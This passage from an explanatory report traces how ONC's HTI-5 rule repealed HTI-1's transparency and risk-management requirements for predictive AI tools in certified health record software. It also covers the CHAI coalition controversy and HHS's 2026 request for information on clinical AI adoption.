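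O'Neill had also heard that start-ups felt they had to join CHAI to compete, and he said that no one should feel compelled to submit work "for the analysis of their competitors". "They don't speak for us," he said of the coalition, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*. HHS Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. shared the op-ed and called CHAI a "cartel".

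Anderson replied that CHAI's work was voluntary and that the group had "nothing to do with government regulation". He said it informed officials, but they made the policy. He told Gizmodo that about 700 of the coalition's 3,000 members were start-ups, which joined to understand their customers, and that each company had only one seat in a working group. But the founding partners, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had guaranteed seats on an advisory board that reported to the board of directors.

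The op-ed overstated CHAI's official role. The federal liaisons had no votes and served for about four months, and CHAI had already given up its laboratories. But the two HHS officials were right that the previous administration had promoted a testing network closely associated with the coalition and that two federal officials had helped write the proposal for it.

Microsoft and Amazon left CHAI after the op-ed, though Anderson said no health care providers did. By February 2026 CHAI was replacing its certified testing and governance partners with a broader partner programme, and had told those companies to stop describing themselves as CHAI-certified.

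### What respondents asked HHS for in 2026

HHS still had to decide how to help hospitals judge AI tools. In December 2025 it published a request for information in the Federal Register on how it could speed up the use of AI in clinical care. Comments closed on 23 February 2026. HHS received more than 7,000 responses, according to *HHS Vows to Prioritize Guidance, Coordination for AI Adoption in Clinical Care* (Bennet, 2026), though Healthcare Dive put the number of comments in the hundreds.

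Several respondents asked for some of what the laboratories were supposed to provide. According to the National Law Review, they wanted standard "model cards" describing AI tools, shared resources for benchmarking and evaluation, and guidance on accreditation.

The SBA's Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government, also held a roundtable on the request. Its *Advocacy Comments on HHS RFI to Increase AI Adoption* (2026) reports that clinicians were concerned about unreliable data, a lack of training and costs they could not recover. Health systems also faced unresolved questions about who was liable when a tool did not count as a medical device.

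At a public webinar on 25 June 2026, HHS's deputy chief AI officer, Arman Sharma, grouped the requests into three needs: better coordination among HHS agencies, practical help with introducing and governing AI, and better ways to evaluate it. Sharma said people looked to the government for "a signal of what is good and what is bad", according to the transcript in HHS's *Accelerating the Adoption of Clinical AI* (2026). He described a demand for technical work to "quantify what exactly good means" for patients and providers choosing a tool.

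Shared benchmarks would make models easier to compare, but each hospital would still need to check that the results applied to its own patients. At the same event, Rick Abramson, the head of the FDA's digital health centre, said the agency wanted to clarify which AI tools it regulated and to match its requirements to their risks. He could not give details because the agency was still developing the policy, Healthcare Dive reported.

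## The departure in January 2025 and the repeal of the transparency requirements

### The end of the term and of Executive Order 14110

HTI-1's requirements for predictive tools took effect on 1 January 2025, the date set in ONC's *HTI Timeline Fact Sheet* (2023). Tripathi left office 19 days later, when Donald Trump became president. The National Coordinator is a political appointee whom new presidents normally replace, so Tripathi's departure did not reflect a judgment of his AI policy. After he left, officials with different priorities oversaw the requirements for almost the whole time they were in force.

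Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on the same day, along with a 2023 Biden order on racial equity that addressed bias in AI. ONC had cited both when it finalised HTI-1, but revoking them did not cancel the rule. A federal regulation generally stays in force until the agency changes it through another public rulemaking.

Two more orders that month gave ONC reasons to start one. On 23 January Trump told agencies to review what they had done under the revoked AI order, and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with a new policy of sustaining American "global AI dominance". On 31 January he told them to reduce what private companies spend on complying with regulations.

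ONC later relied on the first of these orders to justify the repeal. It acknowledged in the Federal Register (2025) that it had proposed HTI-1's transparency requirements more than six months before Biden signed his AI order, but argued that many of its assumptions and aims had matched that order's goals.

### The office and Tripathi after January 2025

Steven Posnack was acting National Coordinator in April 2025, and Thomas Keane later took over. HHS undid much of the July 2024 reorganisation. In March 2026 it returned the AI, data and technology posts to the Chief Information Officer, so the National Coordinator no longer oversaw the department's Chief AI Officer. The office proposed HTI-5 as ASTP/ONC but issued the final rule under its old name, ONC, and included a section on restoring that name.

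Mayo Clinic announced in April 2025 that it had hired Tripathi, who became its chief AI implementation officer. Mayo tests models itself, so it depends less than a small hospital does on what vendors disclose. It is unclear whether Tripathi has commented publicly on HTI-5. The arguments described below for keeping the requirements came from other people.

### What HTI-5 removes

ONC published the HTI-5 proposal on 29 December 2025 and the final rule on 28 October 2026. In both, ONC mainly sought to reduce the certification programme by dropping old requirements for what record software must do and concentrating on the FHIR data format. Landi (2026) reported in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that ONC had significantly scaled back its plans before issuing the final rule. ONC did not keep the AI requirements.

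| | Proposal, December 2025 | Final rule, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Certification criteria removed, out of 60 | 34 | 14 |
| Criteria revised | 7 | 7 |
| Criteria left unchanged | 19 | 39 |
| Source attributes for predictive tools | Removed | Removed |
| Risk management for predictive tools | Removed | Removed |
| Changes to information-blocking rules | Proposed | Put off |
| Estimated savings | $1.53 billion | $1.55 billion |

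The decision support criterion is one of the seven that ONC revised, so it remains in the programme, but without its main AI duties. Under the proposal, certified software would still have had to let users select both evidence-based and predictive tools. It would no longer have had to show users the source attributes, which ONC now called the "AI model card", or let users edit them. Developers would no longer have had to analyse and reduce the risks of the predictive tools they supplied.

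The proposal would also have ended a requirement older than HTI-1, because it would have removed all the source attributes, including those for evidence-based tools. Since 2012, ONC had required record software to show the source of its decision support, such as a citation.

ONC also proposed to narrow the patient data that certified software must make available to predictive tools. HTI-1 covered every item in ONC's core data set, including telephone numbers, which few models are likely to need. The proposal required only a shorter list, plus clinical notes and treatment plans. Developers had told ONC that supporting the whole set was costly and of doubtful value. This complaint was much narrower than their objection to the model cards, and ONC could have addressed it without ending disclosure.

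The final rule left out another AI proposal, which would have specified that the information-blocking rules cover access to records by automated means, including autonomous AI systems. ONC postponed it along with the rest of its information-blocking proposals.

The savings estimate covers the whole rule and does not show how much of the savings comes from the AI provisions. For the proposal, ONC added up the compliance work that developers would avoid from 2027 onwards, with no end date, and discounted later savings by 7% a year. It estimated no implementation costs for developers and did not expect the deregulatory changes to impose costs, so it did not count the information hospitals would lose as a cost.

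### ONC's case for repeal

Makers of record systems had asked for relief soon after Tripathi left. In a letter to Posnack on 16 April 2025, the EHR Association said that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the source attributes while treating patients. It also called it "simply unacceptable" that certified developers faced strict requirements while many other technology companies selling similar AI did not.

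In its proposal, ONC adopted both arguments. It wrote that it had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified a source attribute, or that disclosure had led anyone to remove a poor algorithm or test one on local data. ONC concluded that it had been wrong in HTI-1 to assume that hospitals and health professionals would find the information valuable when choosing tools.

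ONC also withdrew its earlier forecast of the benefits. For HTI-1, it had estimated that transparency could save up to $3 billion over ten years in sepsis care alone, because hospitals would choose more sensitive models. In its repeal proposal, ONC wrote that it understood these benefits "are not being realized" and that it had found no published research showing that disclosure improved how hospitals evaluated or used AI.

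The complaint about unequal treatment was accurate, because a competing tool sold separately was not subject to HTI-1's disclosure duty. ONC acknowledged in the HTI-5 proposal that its limited legal powers made it hard to treat similar technologies alike. Removing the duty from certified developers would make the treatment more equal, but hospitals would have less information about those developers' tools without gaining any about other developers' tools.

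### Whether the model cards had any effect

The lack of evidence ONC cited does not show that disclosure failed. Certified products with the new functions began to reach users at the start of 2025, and ONC published its proposal before the end of that year. A hospital can take months to choose and install a predictive tool. Researchers would need longer to find out whether it had chosen a better one, and ONC's own forecast for sepsis covered ten years.

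Public evidence of use would also be hard to find, because the attributes are inside commercial software. A hospital whose committee reads about a sepsis alert and decides not to switch it on has little reason to publish that. Developers may be able to count how often users open the information, but a count would miss much of the benefit if one careful reading determines whether thousands of patients are exposed to a model.

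In another part of the Federal Register notice, ONC used developers' data to show that clinicians relied on a function. It cited a report that Epic's customers had reconciled 66 million medications in patient records with information from elsewhere. ONC proposed to remove that requirement too, because the function was so widespread that developers would probably keep it. For the source attributes, ONC cited no usage count and relied on the developers' account of clinicians' habits and the lack of public evidence. The developers were well placed to know how their customers used the software, but they also bore the cost of the requirement.

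ONC's hospital survey found that local checking increased between 2023 and 2024. The increase came before the disclosure duty began, so it is not evidence that HTI-1 worked, but it does show that hospitals were taking more interest in evaluation just as the information was about to become available.

A convincing test would compare similar hospitals with and without access to the attributes. It would examine which tools they bought, whether they tested them locally and whether they switched off poor ones. Researchers could also ask purchasing and safety committees what they had read before deciding. If well-informed committees chose the same models as everyone else, that would be evidence that the attributes had no effect. ONC cited no such study for its conclusion in 2025, nor had Tripathi for his more hopeful view in 2023.

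### Comments on the proposal and ONC's replies

A large majority of commenters on the issue opposed removing the model cards, according to Nonalgorithmic's commentary on the final rule, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Some argued that ONC had looked for the wrong readers, because the people most likely to use the information were the hospital governance, purchasing and safety teams that decide whether a tool goes live, rather than doctors on shift.

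ONC accepted that transparency had value but removed the requirements. It replied that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care and that compliance costs discouraged investment. It also said that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

The point about clinicians does not answer the commenters' objection. HTI-1 did not require doctors to read the attributes or even guarantee them access, so low use in patient care was predictable. The proposal did mention administrators, but only to say there was no public evidence that they used the information.

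Leaving safety to the FDA changed ONC's position from 2023, when it refused to exempt even the tools that the FDA already regulated. Nonalgorithmic points out that many decision support tools in record systems fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, and argues that the nondiscrimination rule is the only federal safeguard left for those tools.

That rule addresses discrimination, and a sepsis alert that misses two-thirds of cases in every racial group may be useless without being discriminatory. A hospital that must check its tools for discrimination will also need information from the developer about training data and performance, and HTI-5 ends the developer's federal duty to supply it.

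Makers of record systems were happier with the result. The EHR Association (2026) said it was still evaluating the final rule but was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations. It did not mention the model cards in its statement. Keane defended the rule as a whole, saying that certification should "establish the floor healthcare needs without becoming the ceiling".

Some people still wanted the information. Comments on HTI-5 closed on 27 February 2026, the same week as responses to HHS's request for information on clinical AI, and some of those responses asked for standard model cards. A common format that buyers want differs from the 31 attributes ONC had imposed, and HHS could support one without requiring it. But this interest is hard to reconcile with ONC's conclusion that it had been wrong to think the information would be valuable to hospitals.

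Nonalgorithmic also defends outside checks on AI with an example from Medicare, which is testing AI-assisted review of treatment requests in six states. Records released in October 2026 showed that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the approval rate rose to 84% after human clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests the AI had not. These figures are a good argument for keeping records of how AI performs in use. They are less relevant to HTI-1, which applied to certified record software and not to Medicare's contractors.

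### When the requirements end

The duties to provide source attributes and manage risks end on 28 December 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic. This matches the proposal, in which ONC tied the change in decision support to the final rule's general effective date. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review of the rule by Congress's audit agency, gives 28 December as the general effective date. Three of the rule's numbered amendments take effect on 1 January 2027 instead.

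The requirements will therefore have lasted just under two years, and they still applied in early December 2026. ONC had stopped enforcing some other parts of the certification programme before it formally changed them. In April 2025, for example, it limited what developers had to report about how customers used their products, and in June it relaxed the rules on testing software in real conditions. The proposal cited both decisions but mentioned no similar relief for the AI requirements. This suggests the AI requirements remained enforceable in 2025, though it doesn't show how actively ONC checked compliance.

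From 28 December, a hospital considering a sepsis alert from its record-system developer will have no federal right to see who was in the training data or how well the model performed, though the developer may still choose to share this information. ONC wrote in the proposal that it did not expect removing certification criteria to change how developers built their products. This is plausible for functions that customers use every day, but less certain for model cards, which developers had described as a burden and which could expose weak results.

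Hospitals can write the disclosure requirements into their contracts instead. Nonalgorithmic recommends asking for all 31 attributes at purchase and again whenever the developer updates the model. A large health system may have the bargaining power and specialist staff to insist on this. A small hospital that depends on one company for its entire record system has less of both. Under HTI-1, it had received the same information as the largest buyers without having to negotiate.
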